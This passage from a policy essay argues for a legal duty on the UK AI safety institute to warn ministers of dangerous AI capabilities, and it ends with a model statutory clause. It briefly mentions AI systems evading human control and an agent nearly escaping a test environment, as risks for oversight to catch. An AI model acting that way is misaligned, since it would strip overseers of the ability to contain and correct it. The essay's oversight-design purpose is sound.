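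Quarterly reports would be a decent way to follow a steady trend, but the duty also needs an urgent notice for sudden jumps. If jumps happen at random times, the average wait for the next quarterly report is about six weeks, which can be far longer than the time the institute has with a model before launch.

A good reason to count that deadline in hours is that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

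A fixed deadline of 72 hours is easier to check than "immediately", the word in section 58 of the Financial Services Act, which sounds stricter but leaves lawyers room to argue over its meaning. The starting point matters more than this choice of wording. If the period starts once staff have confirmed a result, a director can keep ordering repeat tests and never be late. It should start when the director first has grounds for suspicion, and staff can confirm the result afterwards.

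### Secret or public

A public warning is hard for a minister to suppress, but it can help attackers or reveal an unannounced product. An institute director who warns in private can name the company and describe the flaw bluntly, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone sent a warning.

The finance rules suggest that the notice could stay confidential but be shown to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, and that the institute could publish the number of notices it sent each year. The chairs would also need to see the institute's test results to know whether it had failed to give a warning it should have given. In an October speech, Narayan, the AI minister, recalled that Britain's early laws on child labor in the mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors. A duty to warn would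 also need inspectors to enforce it, though fewer than four.

The UK government wants to limit international information sharing under its cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If the same limit applied to warnings about AI, the UK couldn't warn Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Kenya, although all four belong to the international network of institutes.

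The most serious objection to a duty to warn is that developers might stop sharing their models, which would leave the institute with nothing to warn about. A company's lawyers may be more comfortable with an institute that is allowed to tell ministers about a dangerous result than with one that is required to.

A duty to warn would probably have little effect on developers' willingness to share their models, because they already share them knowing that the institute briefs ministers about them. Even without such a duty, the institute hasn't always had access, which MPs complained about in 2024, according to Computer Weekly. Keeping notices confidential would remove much of a company's reason to worry.

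The drafter can also deter withdrawal by requiring the directors to tell the minister whenever a developer refuses or withdraws access to a frontier model, so that a company could not avoid a warning by pulling out. A legal right of access would address the problem more fully, though companies might then show the institute only what the law required.

### What the minister must do next

An "act or explain" rule would stop a minister from setting a warning aside without explanation. It wouldn't guarantee a good decision, as some governments' replies to the European housing recommendations showed.

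British governments already have to answer parliamentary committees, normally within two months, according to the front page of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). That is too long for AI, because an ability that doubles every five months grows by about a third in two months. Fourteen days is more reasonable for a written reply, and an alarmed minister can act sooner.

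A minister can't ask about a result that nobody has mentioned, and a later minister may not want to ask. A duty to warn would cover both cases, though some ministers may object that they already ask for briefings, as Burnham did. Narayan said in October that the government takes warnings "extremely seriously". If a government already listens, the duty requires little more than a few letters.

A stronger version of the objection is that formality could spoil a good relationship. If any alarming remark might count as a legal notice, lawyers would start checking what the directors say, and the directors would make fewer such remarks. The Bank of England and the Treasury avoid this by holding regular informal talks as well as exchanging formal notices. An AI law should leave room for informal talks too.

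### Protecting the person who warns

An official who sends an unwelcome warning needs some protection from the minister who receives it. The obvious first step is to ban punishment for honest warnings, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a minister can decline to renew a contract or trim a budget without giving the real reason. Fixed terms for directors would help, since removing a director early would at least attract attention.

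Protection should also cover staff. A tester who believes that the directors are ignoring a dangerous result should be able to send the notice in their place. In October, Narayan advised AI companies to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers", and this advice applies equally well to a government institute.

A duty to warn could lead officials to warn too often to protect themselves. If the law punishes silence but not false alarms, their safest course is to report everything. British banks and other firms can be prosecuted for failing to report suspected money laundering, and together they send the authorities hundreds of thousands of reports a year. An AI law should therefore avoid criminal penalties for a director who makes an honest mistake, whether by staying silent or by raising a false alarm.

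Requiring each notice to state a probability also discourages this habit. A director who puts 40 percent on every notice will look foolish after a few years if nearly all of them prove wrong. With only a handful of notices a year, though, the committee chairs would have to judge each one on its evidence.

### What Parliament and the government have proposed

None of the main British proposals from the autumn of 2026 clearly includes a duty for the institute to warn ministers, though several would make such a duty work better.

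The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on September 14, after an inquiry of more than a year (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It wants an AI Bill that places heavier obligations on riskier systems and requires prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee also wants to ban the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. A single independent body would monitor AI harms and risks, take complaints and punish companies.

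Prior approval could let officials learn about some models earlier, because companies would have to apply before providing them. But the committee's summary does not require the new body to tell ministers what it learns. The proposed ban makes this omission more serious, because a regulator can stop a company from building a forbidden system only if somebody notices in time that the company is getting close.

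Filling four of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November would supply useful parts for a duty to warn:

- Definitions of acceptable risk would help a drafter write the trigger.
- A legal right of access to models would let the institute see more of them.
- Mandatory incident reports would bring in news from companies.
- Protection for whistleblowers would bring in more.

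The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It wrote that the government, "informed by" British research institutions, must decide which risks society should accept. This depends on the institutions informing the government, which a duty to warn would require them to do.

The government's plans are less settled. On October 12 it announced it would consider how companies and others could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. According to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, senior officials admitted to MPs the next day that the government hadn't decided how or when to act. On October 19 the government proposed an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

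Near-miss reports would improve on rules that apply only after someone is hurt. They could reveal that an agent almost escaped from a test environment, but probably not that a model had become far more capable without any such incident. Companies and other organizations would file the reports, so the plans place no duty on the institute.

It may no longer be practical to add a duty to warn to the bill. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at that stage MPs have little room for a wholly new subject. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety. But *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the powers as mainly concerning illegal AI-generated content, and ministers hadn't used them by October.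 A duty to warn would most likely need the AI Bill that the government has been promising since 2024.

### A model clause

A section of that bill could read as follows:

> (1) The directors of the Institute must notify the responsible minister in writing, with a copy to the Prime Minister, if either director has reasonable grounds to suspect that:
>
> (a) AI systems have, or within six months will have, an ability that could defeat safeguards or plans on which public safety depends; or
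>
> (b) a model has passed a threshold in the code of practice.
>
> (2) They must send the notice within 72 hours after either director first has those grounds, without waiting for confirmation or approval.
>
> (3) The notice must state the evidence, the probability of the danger, and whether the notice is a watch or a warning. It is a warning if the probability is 30 percent or above, and otherwise a watch.
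>
> (4) Within 14 days of a warning, the minister must state in writing what the government will do, or why it will do nothing.
>
> (5) The directors must also notify the minister within 72 hours if a developer refuses or withdraws access to a frontier model.
>
> (6) The chairs of two parliamentary committees may inspect, in confidence, all notices, replies and test results.
>
> (7) If the directors fail to give a required notice, any member of staff may give it. Nobody may penalize a person for giving a notice in good faith.

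| Question | The clause's answer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | Yes, a reasonable suspicion or a test threshold | Directors may disagree about what is reasonable |
| "Must" or "may"? | "Must" for the directors, "may" for other staff | Only the two chairs can check that the directors complied |
| Is there a named recipient? | The responsible minister, with a copy to the prime minister | Either may have little interest in AI |
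| Is there a deadline? | 72 hours | The model may already be public |
| Must the recipient respond? | Yes, to a warning, within 14 days | A minister can give a poor reason, and needn't answer a watch |
| What is the legal footing? | An Act of Parliament | Parliament has to pass it first |

Subsection (1) uses the phrase "AI systems" so that it covers a trend across many models, which would be hard to cover with an EU qualified alert. The directors could therefore have sent the minister their worry about self-improving AI as a watch, even though they were highly uncertain and had no single model in mind.

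The clause would leave little time to act on a model that arrives a week before launch. Suppose the institute gets one on March 1, finds something alarming on March 3 and sends a warning on March 6. The company launches on March 8, but the minister's reply isn't due until March 20. The minister would have two days to persuade the company to wait, and the clause wouldn't require it to.
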